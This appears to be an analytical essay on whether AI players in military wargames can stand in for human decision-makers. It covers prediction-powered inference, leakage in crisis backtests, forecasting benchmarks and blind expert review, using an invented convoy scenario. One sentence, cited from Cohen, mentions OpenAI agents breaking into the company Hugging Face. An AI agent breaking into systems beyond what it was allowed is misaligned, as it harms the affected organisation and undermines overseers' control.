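An AI player can match the human average and still mislead Blue. Suppose the staff scores Red's response as 0 for letting the convoy pass, 5 for ordering a boarding, and 10 for firing on the frigate. Half the human teams let the convoy pass and half fire, while the AI player orders a boarding in every run. Both averages are 5, but Blue would prepare for a response that no human team chose.

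Language models often show this reduced spread when they stand in for people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants in surveys and experiments with language models, and cites several comparisons in which the models' answers varied less than people's. Low spread also removes minority choices. In the table above, three human teams in 20 seized a Blue ship in another sea. The AI player never did, though for an exploratory game that may be the most valuable move anyone made.

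The AI player must also respond to changes in the scenario as people do. Hullman and colleagues describe a large project in which Cui and colleagues had models simulate 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, with the same direction and statistical significance. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of cases where the human samples had shown none. So if an AI Red fires less often when Blue gives a warning, the staff cannot assume that a warning would influence people.

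Even small errors can distort such a result if they depend on the factor under study. Suppose the AI player overstates attacks by 10 points when the convoy has an escort and understates them by 10 points when it does not. Its average error across the two versions is zero, but it exaggerates the effect of the escort, which Blue needs to know, by 20 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate. Estimates calculated from those labels were off by about 30 per cent, and their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

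Personas bring a further problem, which researchers call caricature. When Wang and colleagues asked models to answer as members of a particular social group, the answers resembled what outsiders expected of the group more than what its members said about themselves. An AI player told to be a Red admiral may likewise produce Blue's idea of one. If Blue officers play the human Red, they may share that idea, and a close match between the AI and human players would then come from a shared stereotype.

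Hullman and colleagues conclude that a match between simulated and real people in one setting can justify using simulated people to explore, but not to confirm a finding in another setting. A researcher can safely substitute a model for people only if they know that its errors don't change the quantity of interest, and a researcher who knew that would have little need for the simulation. Hullman and colleagues see more promise in using models to choose which experiments to run with people. For the convoy, the staff could use cheap AI runs to find the three or four scenario changes that seem to matter most, then test those in the few games they can run with people.

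### Correcting many AI runs with a few human games

A small human sample can also correct a large simulated one. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. For an average, Hullman and colleagues give a formula that amounts to this:

human average − λ × (model average on the human teams' set-ups − model average on the other set-ups)

A set-up here is one version of the scenario and a description of the team playing it. The weight λ determines how much the model's results count, and when λ is zero, the estimate is the human average.

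Suppose 40 human teams each play Red in a different set-up and 12 of them, or 30 per cent, fire. The AI player fires in 28 of the same 40 set-ups, or 70 per cent, and in 66 per cent of 2,000 other set-ups. With λ at 1, the estimated human rate is 0.30 − (0.70 − 0.66), or 26 per cent. The AI player fired 40 percentage points more often than the human teams in the 40 shared set-ups, so the staff subtracts 40 points from its 66 per cent in the others.

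The correction improves on the human average only if the set-ups in which the AI player fires also tend to be those in which people fire. Let *c* be the correlation between the AI player's choices and the human teams' choices in the same set-ups. With very many AI runs and the best value of λ, *n* human teams provide as much precision as this number would without the model:

n ÷ (1 − c²)

If *c* is 0.35, the 40 teams give about as precise an estimate as 46 teams would alone. To match the precision of 80 teams, *c* would have to be 0.71. The best λ in this example is also about 0.35, which gives an estimate of 29 per cent. Leaving λ at 1 would make the estimate less precise than the human results alone.

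Gains in published work have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, and that the combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions. In two social surveys with 100 human responses, another team gained up to 14 per cent. Both results imply a *c* of about 0.35. If players' backgrounds explain why some human teams fire and others hold back, a model that ignores background, as those in the Stanford experiment did, would add even less.

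The method has four main conditions:

- The human and simulated set-ups must come from the same population, or the staff must weight them to correct for the difference. The condition fails if the human teams are all naval officers and the personas include diplomats.
- Nobody may have trained the AI player on these human results.
- The human sample must be large enough to estimate the model's error. The guarantees hold as samples grow, and 40 teams may be too few to rely on them.
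- The staff must choose the set-ups without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area assumes such a fixed plan, although newer versions relax it. A staff that sends its human teams wherever the AI results look odd would need one of those versions.

*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) adapts the method to models with nonlinear errors, and reports improvements over earlier methods in tests of simulated personas on four real-world datasets. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a related measure, the smallest amount of human data an ordinary statistical algorithm would need to predict as well as the language model. If five human games were enough, the staff would know that thousands of AI runs had added very little.

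Using the model this way does not make it a good imitation of any individual, as *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* says of its own method. The paper also rules out using the method for safety-critical claims without independent human validation. A decision to risk a frigate's crew surely involves a safety-critical claim.

The correction would still change the advice to Blue. The AI player's 66 per cent is far above the 20 per cent threshold for postponing the convoy, but the corrected estimate of 29 per cent has an interval of roughly 18 to 43 per cent, which includes the threshold. The corrected figure is also an estimate of what more teams like these 40 would do, which may not be what Red's government would do.

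### What AI play is evidence of

Wargamers disagree about whether they can learn anything about people from AI players. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, by Jensen, Atalan and Tadross, argues that they can. It was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Tadross works for Scale AI, which sells AI services to governments. The best human players are busy and expensive, and a Washington think tank can hardly invite Chinese or Russian citizens with government connections. The paper therefore proposes training models on selected data to represent each side, including an enemy's doctrine and strategic culture. It cites studies in which AI-generated answers mirrored those of many human subpopulations, and suggests that such data could help in "drawing predictive conclusions for specific sides".

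That evidence does not cover Red's leaders. Researchers can compare a model with a subpopulation's survey answers, but Red's cabinet does not answer surveys. Hullman and colleagues also report that models tend to be less accurate about groups that are poorly represented on the internet. The CSIS paper's proposal to use AI players to push human players towards different viewpoints is stronger, because an unrealistic opponent can still expose a bad plan. The paper also recommends that designers record every prompt so that others can repeat the game.

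Panda and Reddie regard games played entirely by models as a category error because they see a wargame as a way to study human judgment under pressure, using data from human players. Those players bring professional knowledge and attitudes to risk that may never appear in an interview, let alone in a training text. Models learn from what states say publicly about nuclear weapons, and states exaggerate their resolve in public because deterrence depends on it. In private, officials often question how credible nuclear threats are. Red's published threats against blockade-runners may mislead an AI player in the same way, while a former official who has taken part in such private discussions could correct for the exaggeration.

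Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that a model lacks the human quirks that shape decisions. It holds no grudge against the person running the game, does not forget as people do, and draws on more information than even the best-informed expert. In a matrix game, players argue for what their actions should achieve, and she doubts that language models will ever be able to conduct one as a professional would. She also cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face as a sign that models misunderstand why people play games.

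These differences are real, but how much they matter has to be tested. If forgetfulness makes human teams act differently from the AI player, comparing their moves should reveal it, and if their moves do not differ, Blue has less reason to care. People also exploit games. One naval officer used to play a computer game with his radars off until the program switched from two-minute to 30-second turns. He knew from the switch that missiles were on their way, so he turned on his radars and fired.

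League and Dawson's proposal to map the models' own tendencies is reasonable regardless of what AI play shows about people, because machine decisions may become part of real crises. Lamparth and colleagues expect states to try language models in war planning and crisis decision-making. If Red's staff used one to draft its options, Blue would want to know how that model behaves. An AI player would be direct evidence of this only if it were the same model with similar instructions, and Blue is unlikely to know which model Red uses or what instructions Red gives it.

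Panda and Reddie are right that AI play alone is no evidence about people. Their objection is weaker once a staff has compared the AI player with human teams and measured how far they differ. With that comparison, AI play supports claims about players like those teams, in situations like the ones they played. How much it supports claims about Red depends on the quality of the human games.

### Faults in the human games

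Human games go wrong in many ways. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, wrote a catalogue of them for the U.S. Naval War College. They call a pathology whatever makes a game with achievable objectives fail to meet them. Several of the faults they list could distort the 30 per cent of human teams that fired in the convoy comparison:

- Players without the right experience drift towards the level they know. A lieutenant playing Red's president may concentrate on placing patrol boats and neglect the risk of war.
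- Bored players, or players who feel that their choices make no difference, may cause trouble to "stir things up". This could increase the number of attacks.
- Players change their behaviour when officials from their own service are watching. With an admiral in the room, officers may avoid any order that looks reckless.
- Red players may think like Blue, which is called mirror imaging, or follow Red's published doctrine too rigidly.
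- Umpires may leave out information that a real commander would have, such as why an attack failed, and the players' next decision then depends on a gap in the game.
- To finish on time, directors may skip ahead several days, and the umpires then have to assume decisions that the players never made.

Some faults in the human games raise the number of attacks and others lower it, so the staff cannot tell whether the human result is too high or too low. For example, if the human teams held fire because an admiral was watching, their caution accounts for part of the AI player's apparent aggression.

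Faults that affect both groups are harder to notice. In an essay printed with the catalogue, Rubel recalls student officers who kept complaining about the results of their air attacks. The staff eventually found that the simulation treated Blue's aircraft as only 25 per cent effective at night, an assumption that dated from before night-vision goggles. If the convoy game contained a similar error about the frigate's defences, human and AI players might both attack because of it, and their agreement would count as a success in the comparison.

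Small samples are the most obvious weakness, and larger ones usually mean less expert players. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes an online game about nuclear escalation that Sandia National Laboratories helped to build because experiments need far more sessions than experts can attend. The game has three players, fixed rules and no umpires. Even with an audience in the thousands, people often waited several minutes without finding two opponents, and team members took turns logging in to fill the gaps. Most of the sessions used for research involved paid participants, and about a third of all players were unpaid members of the public. Such a game can show how a change in weapons affects ordinary players, but it is weaker evidence of how a cabinet would behave. Whetzel and colleagues add that players who meet in person are more attentive and more immersed.

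The staff can test how much the choice of players matters by comparing groups of human players. Suppose ten of the 20 convoy teams consisted of specialists on Red and ten of general naval officers. If one specialist team and five officer teams fired, the 30 per cent average would describe neither group. The gap between specialists and officers would be 40 points, as large as the gap between the AI player and the human teams as a whole. With ten teams in each group, chance could explain the difference between specialists and officers, so the staff would need more games before concluding that the specialists are more cautious. Until then, it should report the groups separately and avoid adjusting the AI player to fire in 30 per cent of runs.

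## Tests on past crises and short-term forecasts

Human games show how stand-ins for Red's leaders behave. For evidence about real governments, a staff can test the model on events whose outcomes the staff already knows or will know soon. In a backtest, the model predicts past events as if they hadn't happened yet. In a live forecast, it predicts an outcome nobody knows yet, such as whether Red will stop a ship next week. Both tests use questions other than the one about the convoy, so their results apply to the convoy only to the extent that the questions are similar.

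### Choosing past crises

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data is the obvious archive for testing AI outputs against past crises. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025) covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) describe an earlier release, which records the sources, course and outcome of each military crisis, both for the states involved and for the international system. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) report in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* that they have already linked their game software to 496 of the archive's crises as a library of ready-made scenarios.

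For the convoy, a backtest might go like this:

1. Define the class of cases before looking at the outcomes, for example every occasion since 1918 when a state sent ships through waters that a rival had closed.
2. Ask the same question of each case: did the rival fire on a ship within 48 hours of its entry?
3. Write a briefing from material that dates from before the ships sailed.
4. Disguise the names and dates, and check whether the model still recognises the case.
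5. Run the AI player many times on each briefing, and treat the share of runs in which it fires as its forecast.
6. Compare the forecasts with what happened, and with a forecaster who knew only how often such ships came under fire.

The choice of cases can determine a test's result. Events enter the archive because they became crises, so a model that always predicts a crisis may do well. The project also offers data on near crises, which partly corrects this, but a convoy that sailed through unopposed may be missing from both datasets.

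The choice of question can also reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this logical leakage. For example, a tester in 2025 might choose a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, because the answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had died, and a model that knows the date of the test can deduce this. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set, and 10 per cent in another, had answers that could be deduced this way. In a crisis backtest, asking which ship was hit first reveals to the model that a ship was hit.

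Some researchers compare how often models and governments take each type of action, instead of checking individual predictions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) maps the eight actions in an AI wargame onto International Crisis Behavior (ICB) categories and compares the models' behaviour with that of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers. A close match would show that a model escalates about as often as governments did, but not that it escalates in the same crises.

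Staffs that need more detail can use event data. *What is Escalation?* (2024) combined coding by experts and a language model to turn the narratives of 475 crises into 15,487 events, up from 9,358 with the experts alone. An expert had to agree to every detail that came from the model, which limits the risk of model errors entering the answer key.

### Hindsight in the model

Leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches the model through its training data, its tools or the wording of the question. It is the main problem with the ICB archive, because the archive's last crises date from 2021 and the training data of every current model extends well past that year.

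The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a cut-off date. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), using nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions had resolved before the models' training ended and others afterwards. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48 per cent of their advantage on the earlier questions. It removed only 33 per cent in politics and geopolitics, compared with 91 per cent in business, perhaps because the training text covers elections and wars heavily.

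Reading the model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. In models trained specifically to reason, 98.8 per cent of the written reasoning mentioned nothing after the cut-off date, yet these models kept a larger advantage on the earlier questions than the others did.

Search tools also introduce hindsight. Paleka and colleagues searched the web for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018. The city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic, still featured prominently. The pages may have been old, but the ranking probably reflected later events. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also found substantial leakage from ordinary prompting and unfiltered search. A staff should therefore give the AI player a fixed folder of documents from the period.

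Personas need the same care. Brennan and colleagues built personas of historical leaders from sources such as Wikipedia. That may be fine for an ordinary game, but in a backtest the model could learn from such an article what the leader did in the crisis being tested.

A safer option is to use only crises that began after the model's training ended, but the vendor's stated cut-off is only a guide to that date. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cut-off for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told this model that its cut-off was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November, though they concede that it may have guessed. The model's release date is a firmer limit. But a staff that uses only crises newer than its model will have very few to test it on, and even fewer that involve ships.

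### Disguising the crisis

Another approach is to disguise the crisis before showing it to the model. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) did this in *SocietyBench* with five real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran. They replaced every name, shifted all the dates in an event by the same random amount of up to 180 days, and had three language models try to identify the disguised event. They released an event only if none of the three could name it.

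Restoring the real names and dates raised the scores for probability forecasts by only 1.0 point out of 100. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the forecasts did not depend on remembered identities. But a model that had recognized the disguised cases would also gain little from the real names, so their conclusion depends on how reliably the identification check detected such recognition.

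Changing the countries' names is not enough to stop a model from recognising them. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested whether the model GLM-4.7 could identify pairs of disguised countries in active conflict from a list of candidates. The model identified both countries in 45 per cent of pairs when only their names were removed, and in 10 per cent when the disguise also covered capitals, leaders, nationalities and well-known places.

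Some past crises may be impossible to disguise. If a briefing describes a superpower that discovers missiles on a nearby island and surrounds it with warships, it is recognizable as the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 even with the names changed.

A thorough disguise also removes knowledge that the model is supposed to use. Blue wants an AI player that knows Red's doctrine and its leaders' habits, and a backtest with fictional names tests the model without that knowledge. *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026) instead shuffles real names consistently through a database of real events. This helps to separate recognising patterns from remembering facts, but the resulting history contradicts what the model has learned about those countries. A staff can run the test with both real and disguised names, but if the model does worse with the disguised ones, they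 cannot tell from the scores whether it lost a remembered outcome or legitimate expertise.

### Measuring the leak

Testers commonly look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cut-off. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cut-offs, so none of them could have seen an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, the pattern testers usually attribute to leakage. This is probably because a model's background knowledge is less out of date for the months just after its training ended than for later ones. The same effect may explain part of the 52 per cent in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*.

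Real leakage does not have to be complete to distort a score. Suppose a model without hindsight would give a 40 per cent chance to an attack that did happen. Its squared error is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If traces of later reporting pull the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 per cent, the error falls to 0.09. Half of the leaked information has removed three-quarters of the error. In general, if the forecast moves a fraction *w* of the way to the truth, leakage removes this share of the squared error:

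w(2 − w)

Zhang and Stadie checked the formula by training two copies of a model on the same documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how the events turned out. The formula fitted most groups of questions but overstated the effect on the hardest ones. Leakage generally improved forecasts most where a forecast made without it would have been furthest from the truth. Well-documented crises that ended in a surprise, which wargamers most want to use, are therefore the most vulnerable to leakage.

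To measure leakage, a tester needs a comparison from outside the backtest. The tester can check whether error jumps at the model's cut-off, or compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie found one such jump, for GPT-5.5 at its cut-off of December 2025. Neither method works for a current model on the ICB archive alone, because the archive contains no crises after the cut-off.

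A model that predicts past crises well may simply remember them, so a failure on the archive is more informative than a success. If a model predicts past crises badly even though its training text probably describes them, Blue has little reason to expect better predictions about the convoy.

### One outcome per crisis

As with the convoy, history shows only one outcome of a past crisis, and only for the option that a government chose. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war in 1962. A model that put the chance of war at 30 per cent would have a squared error of 0.09, and one that put it at 1 per cent would have an error of 0.0001, but a single peaceful outcome cannot show which estimate was closer to the real danger. There is also no record of what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had bombed the missile sites, so nobody can score an AI player's replays of that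 choice.

Past crises also show only the outcomes of the options governments chose. States are probably more willing to send escorted ships where they expect little resistance. If past escorts were rarely fired on, that may be because governments sent them to safer places, and an escort through Red's blockade could be much more dangerous.

The number of cases limits what even a perfect record can show. Suppose the staff finds 30 cases in which the model predicted that a state would hold fire, and it was right every time. If such predictions really failed 10 per cent of the time, a run of 30 without a failure would still occur about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). With no failures in *n* cases, the upper 95 per cent limit on the failure rate is:

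1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, or just under 10 per cent for 30 cases. Getting it down to 1 per cent takes about 300 cases. A 10 per cent limit is below Blue's 20 per cent threshold for escorting the convoy, but the calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the convoy is a typical member of the group. Repeated crises between the same two rivals provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated crises, and the ICB archive includes 39 protracted conflicts.

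### Scoring live forecasts

Live forecasts avoid hindsight about outcomes. In the weeks before the convoy sails, the staff could ask the model each morning whether Red will stop a merchant ship, extend the closed area or move its missile boats.

The staff could score these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared error used in the consistency tests. They could also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about one in five of the events given a 20 per cent probability should happen. Neither measure is very informative without the base rate, the frequency of the event in the whole group.

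Suppose 1,000 merchant ships pass Red's coast and Red stops 20 of them, a base rate of 2 per cent. Four invented forecasters would score as follows:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 50% for every ship | 0.2500 | Far worse |
| Answers 0% for every ship | 0.0200 | −2% |
| Answers 2% for every ship | 0.0196 | 0% |
| AI model: 20% for 50 ships, 1% for the other 950 | 0.0179 | 9% |

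The last column is a skill score:

1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ Brier score of always answering the base rate)

Always answering 2 per cent scores about 0.02 and is perfectly calibrated, but does not distinguish one ship from another. A vendor could truthfully advertise that score to staff who did not know the base rate.

In this example, Red stops ten of the 50 ships that the AI model flagged and ten of the other 950. The model is well calibrated, and the ships it flagged are about 19 times as likely to be stopped as the others. Its forecasts would be very useful to a shipping office, yet they improve the Brier score by only 0.0017.

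Averages over mixed questions hide this kind of skill. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* has an expected score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 for even odds but only 0.0475 for a 5 per cent event. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions have a base rate of 50 per cent and half 5 per cent. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the even-odds questions scores about 0.125. A second forecaster, who has no skill on the rare events but cuts the error on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and looks better. A staff worried about a missile attack would much rather have the first forecaster, so it should score rare events separately.

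### AI forecasting in late 2026

The best AI systems now seem to forecast short-term events about as well as excellent human forecasters. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions that have no known answers when forecasters submit their predictions. In an earlier ranking, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, did better, with a score of 0.081.

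Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, retrieves recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

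The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same weakness and plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

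Systems on ForecastBench also receive the market price for market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten that price. A system can therefore get close to the superforecasters by staying near the market price, but it would have no market price to follow for a question about the convoy.

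Metaculus, a forecasting platform, hid its professionals' forecasts from the AI bots in a tournament in spring 2026. On 99 shared questions, a team of the best bots scored −1.25 against a team of ten professionals, where a negative score means the humans did better. The 95 per cent interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result is compatible with a draw. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

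People and AI systems also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Winning is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it sounds, because luck matters with so few questions. Paleka and colleagues also note that contestants can improve their chance of winning by betting boldly on one event, such as an election, that affects many answers.

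Backtests are weaker evidence than any of these live results. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two ForecastBench rounds, but both rounds had already resolved. The system's live test had only 64 questions, too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

### Results on conflict

AI systems have a less convincing record on conflict. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the 3,353 questions on security and defence came from ACLED, a database of conflict events. These questions followed a few templates, such as whether violence in a region would increase. Answering them is rather different from judging whether a president will order an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute itself says language models may have an advantage on questions like those from ACLED, because they involve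 looking up data and establishing base rates.

*SocietyBench* covers five events. When six models, including GPT-5.5, had to give probabilities, they did worst on the US-Iran conflict, averaging about 60 points out of 100, where answering 50 per cent to everything scores 50. They averaged about 73 on a dispute over American tariffs. Five events are weak evidence about conflict in general, but the results show that a model's average score can hide large differences between subjects.

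*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the 2026 war in the Middle East, which began after their training had ended. The models received the news available at 11 points in the war's first days and responded to 42 questions with checkable answers. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals among many actors. On 27 February, the day before Israel and the United States struck Iran, news reports described progress in talks. GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model treated these reports as a sign that Washington might still prefer sanctions and diplomacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that the military build-up had gone too far for that.

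The study has three limits as a test of accuracy. The researchers report that they marked an event as not having occurred if it had not happened by the time of writing, at least a week later, although "not yet" might have been the better answer. They also report choosing the 11 points partly by asking people in the region which moments they remembered most vividly, which may have biased the questions towards developments that did occur. Finally, all 42 questions concern one war, so they amount to far fewer than 42 independent tests.

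### From short-term skill to the convoy

Suppose the model has beaten the base rate on 300 daily forecasts about Red's patrols. Blue can use it with some confidence to plan next week's merchant traffic. To support the claim that Red would fire on the frigate, the same skill has to carry over to a different sort of question:

| Tested skill | Skill the convoy claim needs | Evidence that it carries over |
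|---|---|---|
| Events that happen every week | An attack that may have no precedent | Very little, since average scores hardly depend on rare events |
| Counts, prices and elections | A decision by a few leaders | Mixed: good results on one-off market questions, poorer ones on the US-Iran conflict |
| What will happen | What would happen if Blue sent an escort | Only from occasions when somebody sent one |
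| Events that do not depend on the forecaster | An opponent who watches Blue and may deceive it | Almost none from these tournaments |
| A system that searches for news and combines models | An AI player that writes Red's orders | None, unless the staff tests the player itself |

A forecasting record on passive events hardly tests the strategic part of Hanley's scale, where an opponent may act to mislead the forecaster. A typical Metaculus question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, a number Tesla does not choose in order to mislead forecasters. Red, by contrast, might keep its missile boats in harbour to make an attack look unlikely. A model that had learned from 300 ordinary days to treat boats in harbour as a sign of calm would then wrongly predict calm on the day of the attack.

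Nobody can score a forecast of what Red does "if Blue sends an escort" when Blue sends none. If Blue follows the forecasts, the unscored cases are not a random sample. Suppose Blue faces 100 similar decisions over many years. The model gives a 10 per cent chance that Red will attack an escorted convoy in 40 of them and a 65 per cent chance in the other 60. Blue sends escorted convoys only in the 40, and Red attacks four. The model's record looks perfectly calibrated, but none of the 65 per cent forecasts has been tested. If the true rate in those 60 cases was 15 per cent, a risk Blue would have accepted, then Blue kept 60 convoys in port unnecessarily and has no way to find out.

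Blue could fill part of this gap by randomizing less important decisions. For example, it could toss a coin to decide whether a patrol aircraft announces itself by radio before approaching Red's boats, and have the model forecast Red's reaction to both options beforehand. Because the coin decides, the forecasts that Blue can score are a fair sample of all of them. After a few hundred flights, the staff would know whether the model can predict how Red responds to small actions by Blue. The method can't be used for major decisions, such as sending a frigate into a blockade, because no government would leave them to chance.

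## Expert review and over-trust

A model's forecasting record comes from questions other than the one about the convoy, so to judge the convoy prediction, a staff will usually ask people who know Red whether it looks right. Wargamers call this face validation, and an output that passes has face validity. The check is quick and doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a busy staff may run no other.

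An expert's objection is often more useful than approval because the staff can check the reason for it. If a specialist says that Red's missile boats cannot fire in such heavy seas, the staff can look up the boats' limits. Approval mainly shows that the output fits what the expert already believes. If Red is going to surprise Blue, a correct prediction will probably look wrong to Blue's experts. In the human games, three of the 20 teams had Red seize a Blue ship in another sea, and a panel asked to score plausibility might well have rejected that order.

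### Setting up a blind review

In an ordinary review, someone hands the AI player's order to a colonel and asks what he thinks. He knows that a machine wrote it, he may know what answer the staff hopes for, and he has nothing to compare it with. A more informative review would mix 20 orders from the AI player with 20 from human teams playing Red:

1. Fix the criteria before anyone reads an order. They might ask whether Red's forces could carry it out, whether Red's chain of command would issue it, and whether it uses only what Red knew at the time.
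2. Have an editor who will not rate the orders put all 40 into the same format and roughly the same length, without changing what they tell Red's forces to do.
3. Remove the labels and shuffle the orders.
4. Have the raters work separately and hand in their scores before they discuss anything.
5. Ask for one score for the writing and another for the content.
6. Ask each rater to guess which orders came from the AI player.

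Raters' guesses about which outputs came from AI show whether the blinding worked. If half the outputs came from AI and half from people, a rater who cannot tell them apart will guess right about half the time. A rater who guesses right on 35 of 40 can usually tell them apart, so their scores may reflect their opinion of AI rather than the quality of the outputs.

AI text is difficult to disguise because it has recognisable patterns. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of academic research. The AI reviews were coherent but tended to be more positive and to focus on general qualities such as clarity and sound method, while human reviewers more often named a concrete problem. The AI reviews also often repeated the official grade descriptions, such as "world-leading", which the human reviews never used. An editor can delete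 stock phrases but should not add missing detail, because an order so general that it would fit any blockade deserves a low score for content.

Separate scores for writing and content help only if the raters can keep the two apart. To test that, the staff can prepare each order in four versions, sound or flawed and polished or terse, and show each rater only one of them. The average content scores, invented here, might be:

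| | Polished prose | Terse notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sound order | 7.8 out of 10 | 6.2 |
| Order with a serious flaw | 7.1 | 5.3 |

Polished prose adds about 1.7 points and the flaw removes only 0.8, so a flawed order in good prose outscores a sound one written as notes. A language model writes good prose whatever the quality of the order. These raters would therefore give the AI player higher content scores even if its orders were worse than the human teams'.

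### What agreement between raters shows

Raters influence one another, especially when one of them is a senior officer. Epstein describes a remedy from Mouat's handbook for professional games, in which everyone writes down the odds independently and reveals them at the same time. In groups of fewer than about 20, Mouat takes the median, so that one extreme rating cannot skew the result, and he records the spread. Some of his other methods allow a vote of "not sure". He treats the number of these votes as a sign of how important and how divisive a result is. A staff that forced every rater to choose would lose this information.

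The simplest agreement statistic, the percentage of orders on which two raters agree, can be misleading. Suppose two officers each call 90 per cent of the orders credible, and they agree on 84 per cent. Chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, so the staff should use Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected formula already applied to models:

(0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so these officers barely agree about which orders are credible. The staff should also decide beforehand how to treat ties and "not sure" votes. Epstein cites a survey by Rao and Callison-Burch in which the same verdicts gave very different agreement figures depending on such choices, which were often unreported.

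Totals can hide disagreement too. When Epstein replaced the rulebook with a panel of four AI judges, 40 of 378 outcomes changed, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successful actions differed by only eight. Staff who compared only the totals would have concluded that the panel and the rulebook produced almost the same outcomes.

A high kappa shows that the raters understood the criteria in the same way, but they may still be wrong, since officers can share errors just as models do. If the raters disagree widely, the staff should fix the criteria or report the disagreement, because an average would hide it.

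### Planting errors

A staff can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them orders that contain known ones. The staff takes 20 sound orders, inserts one error into a copy of each, and gives the two versions to different reviewers. The detection rate is the share of flawed copies in which the reviewer flags the inserted error. The staff also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound copies in which a reviewer reports the same kind of error, because a reviewer who objects to everything will flag every inserted error.

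Both rates matter when an order passes review. Let *e* be the share of the AI player's orders that contain a certain error, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of approved orders that still contain the error is:

e(1 − d) ÷ (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Suppose *e* is 30 per cent for each of three errors, and the invented results are:

| Planted error | Flagged in flawed copies | Flagged in sound copies | Approved orders that still contain it |
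|---|---|---|---|
| Boats cover 90 nautical miles in an hour | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4% |
| Order goes to boats that sank two moves earlier | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 14% |
| Naval command gives an order that only Red's cabinet can give | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 27% |

The reviewer's approval is good evidence that the travel times are correct. But it lowers the chance of an error in the chain of command only from 30 per cent to 27, so the staff learn little about that part from the review. They could ask a specialist on Red's government to check it, or have a program check the order against a list of who may authorise what.

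The staff should tell reviewers that some orders contain planted errors, without saying which, and withdraw those orders afterwards so that nobody uses one in a real plan. The staff should also mix these orders in with ordinary work, since people who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

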